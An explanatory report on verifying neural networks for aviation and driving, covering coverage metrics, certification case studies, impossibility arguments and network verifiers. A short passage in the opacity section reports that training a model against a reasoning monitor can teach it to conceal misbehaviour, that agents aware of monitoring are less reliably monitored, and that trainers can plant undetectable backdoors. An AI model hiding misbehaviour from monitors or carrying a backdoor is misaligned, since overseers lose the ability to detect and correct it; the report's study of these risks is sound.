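Suppose the layer has two units, both biases are zero, and the inputs are 1 and 2. The first unit has weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 3 and the program takes the first branch. The second has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is −1 and the program takes the other branch. Both loops have also repeated and then ended, so with a single test every statement has run and every decision has gone both ways. Each decision contains only one condition, so the same test also achieves 100% MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in aviation.

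A layer with a hundred million weights can use the same code. One input still covers all of it if at least one unit has a positive sum and at least one doesn't, which is true of nearly any input to a large network. Coverage can also be complete when the weights are wrong. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels would be useless, but one input could still give 100% coverage.

If a conventional program handles snow in a separate branch, a coverage tool will flag that branch when no test involves snow. A neural network trained without examples of snow has no corresponding line of code for the tool to flag.

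*DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on testing neural networks, similarly reports that ten randomly chosen inputs achieved 100% code coverage on all fifteen networks tested, which included image classifiers, steering systems and malware detectors. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, say that a single test case can be enough for full code coverage.

A programmer could make full coverage harder to reach by writing a separate "if" statement for each unit. Testers would then need inputs that make every unit's sum positive at least once and non-positive at least once. But the network would behave as before, so the coverage figure would depend on how the programmer wrote the code. The test would also still be weak, because two inputs could in principle switch every unit both ways, while a thousand units can be on or off in up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

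### A sign reader at Level D

These objectives don't apply at Level D, so failing them doesn't matter there. Developers of Level D software don't have to write low-level requirements, trace them to the code or achieve structural coverage. They must write high-level requirements, review them, test the program against them under normal and abnormal conditions, and check that every requirement has a test. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a trained network can meet all the applicable objectives, provided it learns from labelled examples and nobody changes it in service.

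*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* applies the ordinary software checks to a hypothetical system that finds and reads airport signs through a camera while an aircraft taxis. In the lowest-risk version, the system reads each sign aloud to a pilot who is also watching for signs, so a failure would have little effect on safety. The network had to find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, process each image within 100 milliseconds, and achieve an average precision above 95%. The researchers chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily, since no real aircraft project depended on them.

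The researchers found no public collection of airport sign images, so they generated about 1,000 with a flight simulator, at four airports and in varied weather and light, and kept 500. They set aside 30% of these for testing and added about 50 real frames, mostly from cockpit videos on YouTube. At first the network did worse on the test images than on those used to tune it. They reviewed the failures and found that some conditions had too few training images and some labels marked the signs' positions imprecisely. They corrected these problems and repeated the process until the network passed, with an average precision above 99% on the simulated and real images combined.

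This ordinary debugging worked, which supports the "just software" position, but the test results are weak evidence of reliability. Even a perfect score on 200 randomly chosen images would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. The researchers had also used test failures to decide what to fix, so the final score probably overstates the network's accuracy. They tested it on a PC rather than the flight hardware, reasoning that hardware testing is the same for any software. These limitations don't prevent compliance at Level D, where a pilot who misses the spoken message can still read the sign.

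Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, has since taken a real product through a similar process. The product is a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and it replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing power. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a way for the company to show that the network complies with the regulations at Level D. The case is also favourable because the old algorithm provides an independent source of right answers to compare the network with, which a sign reader lacks.

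### The same network at Level C

Dmitriev and colleagues described two more demanding versions of the sign reader. One warns the crew when the aircraft is about to pass a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they don't respond, which puts it at Level C. The other guides an aircraft that taxis itself, at Level B or A. All three versions use the same network, so its weights and test results would be identical at every level. But from Level C upwards, the developers would also have to meet the objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage.

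A follow-up paper, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), reached Level C by adding a second network. A different person developed it, using a different design and programming language, and trained it on images from a different flight simulator. A simple monitor compares the two networks' outputs and marks the result invalid if they disagree about the type of sign or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. The paper argues that each network then needs to meet only Level D, although the whole system is at Level C.

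They examined 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. They met 14 directly and four more by testing the network instead of the compiled program. They justified the other five, including traceability and statement coverage, by pointing to the two-network design. That design didn't make the network any easier to trace or cover, so they argued that the monitor would catch errors those checks might have missed.

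That argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program showed that separate development doesn't make failures independent. The researchers measured how closely the two networks' boxes overlapped on test images. This shows how often the networks agree, but they can agree when both are wrong. Luettig and colleagues note that nobody has proved that learned components can be kept independent. European regulators may not accept the argument either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, they allow no reduction in level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system.

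The researchers did make progress on a different kind of traceability by tagging each training image with the requirements it served, such as the airport, weather and time of day. The tags showed, for instance, that 228 images depicted fair weather and only 48 depicted snow. A reviewer can use these tags to find gaps in the data, but not to determine which weights deal with snow or whether the network has learned to recognise signs in snow.

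These problems also arise with simpler inputs than images. Luettig and colleagues built a network that identifies the colour of a light-emitting diode from its current and voltage, so that an aircraft computer can recognise which light is plugged into it. They considered it for cabin lighting, at Level D, and for emergency lighting, at Level A. Their written argument for the Level A version left several objections unanswered. They had no accepted measure of when they had tested enough and couldn't be sure they had thought of every source of unintended behaviour.

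### Counting neurons instead of lines

Since code coverage is uninformative, researchers have tried to measure coverage of the network itself. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The same ten inputs that covered all the code covered at most 33.1% of the units in any of the networks, and 0.3% in the largest image classifier. The measure also responds to differences between inputs. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active units on average, compared with about 46 for images of different digits.

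A test set with high neuron coverage can still miss many faults. Three detectors of malicious PDF files had 100% neuron coverage on their full test set. Starting from 2,000 files, *DeepXplore* generated between 789 and 1,253 inputs per detector on which the detectors disagreed, which means at least one detector was wrong on each input. Conventional programs can also have many bugs despite full statement coverage, so this result doesn't rule out neuron coverage as a measure. But test sets with higher coverage should at least tend to find more faults.

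Most of the studies that have looked for such a link have found little or none:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with measures of robustness. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one of these measures and no significant correlation with another.
- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined a measure modelled on MC/DC. In 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, coverage was lower where more of the images were adversarial, meaning that someone had altered them to cause errors. The correlation was −0.54.
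- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection".

Other results are more favourable. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that generating tests to raise coverage finds fewer defects than following the network's gradients, which show how each change to an input alters the output. But retraining with gradient-based methods couldn't repair the defects that the coverage method had found, so the two methods seem to expose different weaknesses. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests failed more often when they covered more of a network's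 "critical pathways". That could help engineers locate faults, but not decide when to stop testing.

These studies leave some room for doubt. Several used small standard image collections, and adversarial images don't closely resemble the effects of rain, glare and dirt that an aircraft camera would encounter. Still, a developer who wants a regulator to accept neuron coverage in place of statement coverage needs evidence that it works, and most of the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't.

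Newer measures have problems too. Neural Coverage, a leading measure from 2023, is based on how much the outputs of a network's units vary, and vary together, across the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. The paper that introduced Neural Coverage proposed counting a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the +5 and −5 tests come first, the final score is 62.5, and if they come last it is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide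 when they have finished.

Even a neural network coverage measure that predicted faults well would not help engineers decide what to do about the parts their tests miss, as structural coverage does for ordinary code. When tests miss a line of code, engineers can ask what the line is for, then add a test, add a requirement or delete the line. They can't make that choice for a network unit that the tests never activate, because nobody knows what the unit is for or whether it should be there.

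### How far the position holds

The "just software" position is right about much of the job. Conventional checks work on the code that runs a network, on its conversion and compilation, and on the records of which version is installed. These checks matter because even a perfectly trained network is dangerous if a bug feeds it the wrong camera image. Where a failure would do little harm, the existing standard is also sufficient for the network itself, as the Level D studies show. The position is wrong about the learned function at Level C and above, because the checks engineers use to understand conventional software either can't be done on the weights or reveal nothing about them.

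A defender could reply that nobody needs to look inside the network. Aircraft makers qualify hardware by its performance, and Durand and colleagues propose doing the same for networks by estimating the probability of failure over the whole operating domain. In their example, a landing system may miss the runway no more than once in 10,000 approaches, because other equipment checks its output. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss. A simulator could provide them if engineers can show that its images are close enough to real ones. The same method would need about three billion approaches at the one-in-a-billion rate that Durand and colleagues list for catastrophic failures.

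## Testing the arguments that verification is impossible

The ordinary checks reveal little about a learned function at Level C and above, but other methods might still work. Showing that verification is impossible therefore requires an argument that applies to every method. The main candidates are based on undecidability, the amount of computation required, missing specifications, the opacity of the weights, adversarial examples and change.

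Some of these arguments start from proven theorems. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed more than forty impossibility results relevant to AI, from fields including logic, control theory and economics. They found that some theorems were too specific, or had hidden assumptions that limited their use, and concluded that the results from logic rule out "100%-guarantees" of security. *On Controllability of AI* uses such results to argue that if controlling AI requires solving a sub-problem that nobody can solve, then nobody can control AI. The inference is valid, but an engineer still has to check whether a given component poses that sub-problem.

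### Undecidability

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a program, H. A programmer could then write another, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then loops forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". When D runs on its own text, H's answer is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

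Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program computes, not how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never issues an unsafe command" meets both conditions, so no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI. It defines a "judge" function that labels each output acceptable or unacceptable for its input, and shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI always satisfies the judge.

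The argument depends on the word "arbitrary". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that Rice's theorem doesn't make the question undecidable for every particular function. For example, we can prove that a program whose only instruction is "print 0" never prints 1. A checker may also return "can't tell" for some programs, which engineers can then redesign until it returns a definite answer. Avionics programmers already do something similar when they avoid recursion.

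Decidability is especially easy to establish for a trained network with frozen weights that makes a single pass from input to output. Such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so a computer could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. A controller with five 8-bit inputs has about 1.1 trillion cases, which would take 13 days to test at a million a second. A greyscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ cases, far too many to test, although the problem is still decidable.

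Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties and make sure that it always stops, a recommendation they repeat in a journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Loops are the main danger. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and an agent may call the model repeatedly, so neither is certain to stop. A limit on the number of steps restores decidability, but the check may still take too long to be practical. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable bound, yet a computer that examined a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to get through that many.

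Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that limiting the question to finite systems doesn't make safety verifiable in general. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. But an aircraft maker needs approval for one network on one computer, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide this case. The stronger claims concern systems that can carry out any computation and rewrite themselves, which a pedestrian detector that makes one pass per image cannot do. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* restricts its proof of unpredictability to AI that is "sufficiently expressive", which also excludes such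 a detector.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that even some single decisions that comply with a policy are impossible to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy as one string, x, and proves that for any sound formal system there is a threshold beyond which no value of n lets the system prove "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search for such a proof and print x, which would contradict the claim that x is complex. The conclusion about certification doesn't follow, because the unprovable part may be the statement about complexity. If the policy is "never command more than 30 miles an hour", a checker only has to compare one number with 30, however complicated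 the camera image is.

### Computational cost

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

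The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The task in 3SAT is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". The network takes a 1 or 0 for each variable and outputs the number of satisfied clauses. If the puzzle has 50 clauses, determining whether the network can ever output 50 also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

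A network also accepts inputs such as 0.3, however, and the original proof didn't exclude them properly. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired it by adding, for each input x, a small group of units that computes

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

z is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring z = 0 limits x to the values the puzzle needs. They also proved that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with one layer, but has a fast solution if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and standard methods can settle the question quickly, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

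NP-completeness concerns the worst case. No known method is fast on every network, but that doesn't determine how long a particular network takes to check. Katz and colleagues examined 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. The researchers still proved several properties, for example that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter for the proof.

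Conventional verification faces worst cases at least as bad. Chip designers routinely use solvers for logic puzzles like the one above. Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a standard form of model checking is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. If worst-case hardness ruled out verification, it would also rule out much of what engineers already do successfully. Großmann, who thinks general guarantees of alignment are infeasible, accepts that hardness results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

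The difficulty of exact verification doesn't depend on precisely arranged weights that a little random noise would disrupt. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved, under a standard assumption about NP, that no exact method can be fast on average for every starting network, even after noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 is added to every weight. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

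Some other questions a certifier might ask are even harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several, including the search for a backdoor, a trigger planted during training that makes a network misbehave whenever it appears. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks that repeatedly take their own output as input. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) covers a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

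| Question | Worst-case difficulty | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| Can any input in a stated region give a forbidden output? | NP-complete, even with at most four units in a layer | Bournez and colleagues |
| Does some trigger from a finite set of patterns work as a backdoor? | One level above NP in the standard hierarchy | Wurm |
| Can errors in the stored weights cause a forbidden output? | As hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities | Wurm |
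| Do two simplified transformers always agree? | May need an amount of memory exponential in their size | *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* |
| Can a network running in a loop ever reach a forbidden state? | NP-complete with a short step limit, undecidable with none | Bournez and colleagues |

The last row connects the amount of computation verification takes with undecidability. A learned controller runs in a loop, since each command changes what its sensors read next. But an engineer can limit the question to a fixed number of steps, such as whether an emergency brake prevents a collision within the next ten seconds, which is only 100 steps at ten decisions a second. The undecidability proof also relies on storing an unlimited amount of data in the digits of a single number, which no flight computer can do.

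The arguments do identify a real barrier, which is the amount of computation a proof can require. Nobody can promise in advance that a proof will finish, and *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* says that proofs about transformers remain "largely out of reach". Engineers can respond by using smaller networks, asking narrower questions, or accepting a method that sometimes fails to reach an answer.

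### No specification

Engineers can't verify a system if they can't state what to prove, even with a faster computer. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. They then ask what the specification could be for the part of a driverless car that distinguishes people from other objects.

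An attempt to write one shows the difficulty. Let w be a scene on the road, c(w) the image that the camera makes of it, and N the network. The requirement might read:

for every scene w in the operating domain, if w has a pedestrian in the car's path, then N(c(w)) = "pedestrian"

This has the form of a specification, but two of its parts are undefined. Nobody has a formula that tells a pedestrian from a statue, a poster or a person on a scooter. Nobody has an exact formula for c either, because it would have to cover every coat, shadow and smear on the lens. A driving simulator has both, because its programmers know where they put the pedestrians and how the software draws them. A proof could cover every scene the simulator can produce, but engineers would still have to show that real streets give the network the same kind of input.

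Seshia and colleagues propose avoiding the problem of defining a pedestrian by specifying the behaviour of the whole car. "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and gives engineers a clear test of success. It is the right requirement to start from. But the car still detects objects through its sensors, so a proof that it keeps its distance needs a model of how objects, including pedestrians, appear to those sensors. That model needs the definition that the requirement left out. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables such a model needs. If engineers allow for every conceivable behaviour instead, the checker reports so many unrealistic failures that its output is useless.

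The argument applies equally to a pedestrian detector written by hand, because the task itself has no complete specification. But the premise is false for functions that engineers can already specify, such as aircraft collision avoidance. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that no certification method for machine learning existed yet. It attributed part of the difficulty to the need for a specification to now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

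For perception, the argument rules out a proof that the detector is correct, but testers can still gather statistical evidence, within the usual limits of testing. People nearly always agree on whether a given image contains a pedestrian, so testers can check the detector's answer for each image against human judgment.

Broader goals lack even that agreement. Großmann argues that "human values" don't define a single target for an AI system, because people disagree, their behaviour only partly reveals their values, and those values change. Testers checking whether a general-purpose model behaves "in line with human values" therefore have to decide whose judgement counts before they can label any examples.

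### Opacity

Bloomfield and Rushby set out a strong version of the opacity argument in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). In what they call the dependability perspective, strong assurance requires near-complete understanding of a system, so a large network whose weights nobody can interpret cannot be strongly assured. In the "trustworthiness" perspective, analysis, testing and restrictions can still provide some assurance. They see merit in both.

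The argument assumes that people can have strong confidence in a system only if they understand it, and the collision-avoidance networks are a counterexample. Katz and colleagues also thought that people can't understand large networks, so they wrote a program to do the reasoning. The program established that certain outputs can't occur, without anyone knowing what any unit stands for. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this works for networks with few inputs, but not for networks at the scale used for perception, which also lack formal specifications.

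So opacity matters most when a specification is missing. If engineers can state the property they need, a program may be able to check it without anyone reading the weights. If they can't, a reviewer would want to inspect what the network bases its decisions on. For example, it might recognise pedestrians by their shape or by the pavement they usually stand on, and a reviewer can't tell which by reading the weights.

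Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a network do. Großmann cites recent work that detects misbehaviour from a model's internal representations, such as attention maps, which record how strongly a transformer links each part of its input to the others. Other researchers monitor the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Großmann reports that this can expose hidden misbehaviour, but that training a model against the monitor can teach it to conceal the misbehaviour. Monitoring is also less reliable when an agent has information that it is being monitored.

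These methods have given engineers new ways to find faults, and a warning sign inside a network can be valuable evidence that it is unsafe. But they haven't made it possible to trace requirements to weights, and the absence of a warning sign is only weak evidence of safety. Wurm describes a result by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Sabotage is therefore a concern for an aircraft maker that buys a trained network, though it may not be for one that trains its own.

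No theorem shows that networks must remain opaque. Even Brcic and Yampolskiy, who are sympathetic to impossibility claims, marked the "unexplainability" of AI as unproven. The opacity of today's large networks therefore reflects current limits on people's ability to explain them, and it could decrease.

### Adversarial examples

Seshia and colleagues point out that adversarial examples, altered inputs that cause a network to make mistakes, may look unchanged to a person. This is alarming for anyone who relies on tests, because a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical.

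The number of inputs is part of the explanation. Suppose a single unit reads 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, in whichever direction raises the weighted sum. The sum rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 6, which can easily be enough to change the output. If the directions were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the sum would typically move by about 0.015. Random testing is therefore very unlikely to find the changes an attacker can calculate.

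The same calculation suggests that chance alone will rarely produce an adversarial example of this kind. A system that has to withstand attackers therefore needs protection against such changes much more than one that faces only ordinary wear and weather. Rain or low sun causes a different problem, changing an image so much that a network can fail on it without any attacker.

Bloomfield and Rushby see adversarial examples as a symptom of machine perception working backwards from effects (the image) to causes (the objects), which they consider inherently error-prone. As a long-term direction, they suggest building systems that work forwards from causes to effects, as many scientists think human perception does. Such a system keeps a model of its surroundings, predicts its next sensor readings, and treats a large prediction error as a sign that something is wrong.

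The existence of adversarial examples is a weak argument that verification is impossible. Researchers have found these defects in particular networks, but no theorem shows that every useful network must have them. Katz and colleagues also proved robustness for some inputs to the collision-avoidance networks. Such a proof rules out every adversarial example within a stated distance of the input. The remaining obstacles are that these proofs take a lot of computation for large networks and that each one covers only a small range of inputs. A proof about a photograph of one street doesn't apply to a photograph of another.

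### Change

Evidence about a component may go out of date because the component changes or because the world does. Changes to the component are easier to deal with, because developers can usually freeze a component that would otherwise keep learning in service. For systems that rewrite themselves, Gumbau Mezquita proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change, and concluded that only a system that has stopped changing can have lasting certification. The proof covers a broad class of possible modifications, but it doesn't rule out an updater that installs a new version only after a checker has proved it safe. Such an updater would have to reject many useful changes. The theorem doesn't apply if developers freeze the weights and treat each update as a new component, but they then have to repeat the verification for each update.

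They can't freeze the world. Suppose a detector misses one in 10,000 of the pedestrians it meets when it enters service. People then start to ride a new kind of scooter, and the detector misses one in ten of them. Once the riders make up 1% of the people on the road, the overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011

This is 11 times the original rate, although nobody has changed the detector. The earlier test results are still accurate, but only for the streets as they were before the scooters arrived. A formal proof has the same limitation, because its conclusion holds only while its model of the environment is accurate.

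An AI system may itself influence the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Similarly, if pedestrians learned that driverless cars always stop, they might step out in front of them more often.

Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers identify the assumptions a system depends on about its environment, then monitor them in operation. This suits components whose surroundings can be described with a few measurements. A flight controller may depend on airspeed and altitude staying within certain ranges, which instruments can check. A pedestrian detector, however, depends on people continuing to look like those in its training data. No instrument measures that directly, and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs give only partial protection.

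Changes in the world and the missing specification make each other worse. Without a formula for "pedestrian", engineers have to rely on examples, which only describe the world as it was when someone collected them. A formula would at least still apply when pedestrians' appearance changed. These two arguments are the most serious for perception in open environments, because neither more computing power nor a better proof method would answer them.

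### Barriers of principle, of cost and for some components

The table groups the six arguments by the kind of barrier to verification that remains after each argument is tested. The last column applies the arguments to a pedestrian detector with frozen weights, used on city streets.

| Kind of barrier | Argument | What it rules out | Weight for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| In principle | Undecidability | One procedure that judges every program correctly, or certain verdicts on arbitrary self-modifying systems | None |
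| Cost | Computational cost | A promise that an exact proof will finish for any network | Moderate, since the network is large |
| Cost | Adversarial examples | Trust in untested inputs merely because they resemble tested ones | Moderate, and higher if attackers are likely |
| Some components | Opacity | Review of a large network's reasons with today's methods | High, because no specification makes up for it |
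| Some components | No specification | A proof that the component is right, for tasks that nobody can define | Very high |
| Some components | Change | Permanent reliance on evidence from the past, in open environments | Very high |

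## Proving properties of a trained network

Formal proofs can provide evidence about a trained network that test scores and coverage measures can't. Proving a property of a network is NP-complete in the worst case, but programs called network verifiers finish many such proofs in seconds.

Engineers give the verifier a trained network f, a precondition P that defines a region of inputs, and a postcondition Q that the outputs must satisfy. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the verifier's task as deciding whether

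for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true

An input that satisfies P but whose output breaks Q is a counterexample, and a single one is enough to refute the property. Most verifiers work roughly like this:

1. Calculate bounds on the outputs over the whole region. If every output within the bounds satisfies Q, the property holds.
2. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, look for a counterexample by trying inputs that seem likely to break Q.
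3. If that also fails, split the problem into smaller cases and repeat the process for each one.
4. Stop after proving every case, finding a counterexample or running out of time.

A timeout leaves the question open. The property may still be true, but nobody has shown it.

### A proof by hand

A network with two ReLU units is small enough to verify on paper. Its first layer comes from a worked example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*:

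y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property to prove is that y is at most 2.5. The simplest way to calculate bounds is to work out the range of each unit separately:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives between 0 and 1.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so the second ReLU gives between 0 and 2.
- y therefore lies between 0 and 3.

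Since 3 is more than 2.5, these bounds don't prove the property. They are loose because they don't account for both units depending on the same inputs. The first unit reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while the second reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, so y can never be 3.

The verifier now splits the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂. The second unit needs no split, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative here. In each case the ReLUs disappear and leave a simple sum:

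- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ < x₂, then y = 0 + (x₁ + x₂), which is also at most 2.

The two cases cover every allowed input, so y is at most 2 and the property holds. If the engineers had asked whether y is at most 1.5, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, for which y = 2.

### Constraint solving and bound propagation

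Verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid splitting on every unit. One family searches for a solution to a list of constraints. These are the linear equations that connect the units, a ReLU condition for each unit, and the opposite of the property, such as "y is more than 2.5". A solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, the best-known early solver of this kind. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex solves the linear equations first and deals with the ReLU conditions only as needed. It can often ignore many of them, which limits the exponential growth in the number of cases that *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes. Reluplex is sound, meaning that any property it reports as proved is true, and complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time.

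The other main family, bound propagation, encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. If a unit's weighted sum h can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never exceeds

u(h − l) / (u − l)

In the example, the first unit has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding the second unit gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₁ + x₂ = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5

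The right-hand side is at most 2.5, so this method proves the property without any split. Its bound is tighter than the one from separate ranges because the formula still contains x₁ and x₂, which preserves part of the connection between the units. But it can't prove that y is at most 2.4, although that is also true. Bound propagation alone is therefore sound but incomplete. Verifiers make it complete by adding branch and bound, which splits undecided cases and recalculates the bounds for each part.

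Graphics processors can calculate the bounds for many cases at once, and this combination now gives the best results, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Some tools in the competition offer weaker guarantees. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". This method is a form of testing, since an input the search missed could still violate the property.

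### From days to seconds on ACAS Xu

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's logic is a very large table of advice, and researchers trained the 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, to reproduce the table in less memory. Each network takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions and speeds and scores five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

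The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote most of the properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving closer. Perception lacks usable specifications like this.

Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. Its proofs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Researchers still use these networks as a benchmark, with 186 combinations of network and property. In July 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each, and one of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for most. The property held in 139 cases, and the verifiers found counterexamples in the other 47.

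### The 2026 competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on equally expensive hardware. In 2026 its main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple baseline, which searches for a counterexample and then propagates bounds without splitting, solved 1,551, about half as many.

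The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets of questions.

| What the network does | Number of weights and other parameters | Property | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice suits the situation | 186 of 186 |
| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, expected direction of change, output ranges | 62 of 62 |
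| Controls a simulated quadrotor | 275 | Stability of the controlled system | 80 of 80 |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay small | 68 of 69 |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Robustness | 18 of 18 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Classifies small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 123 of 200 |
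| Recognises traffic signs, with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | Robustness | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner answered every question about the largest network, partly because some of the questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It answered fewer than two thirds of the questions about the transformers, which are over a thousand times smaller but use more complicated operations than ReLUs. The quadrotor controller is tiny, yet only two tools answered more than about a tenth of the questions about it.

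The 94% is also not the chance of verifying a network in a real product, because the people who propose questions choose networks that the tools can process. For example, the transformers have only two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. Some proposers also remove easy questions, which instead lowers the percentage.

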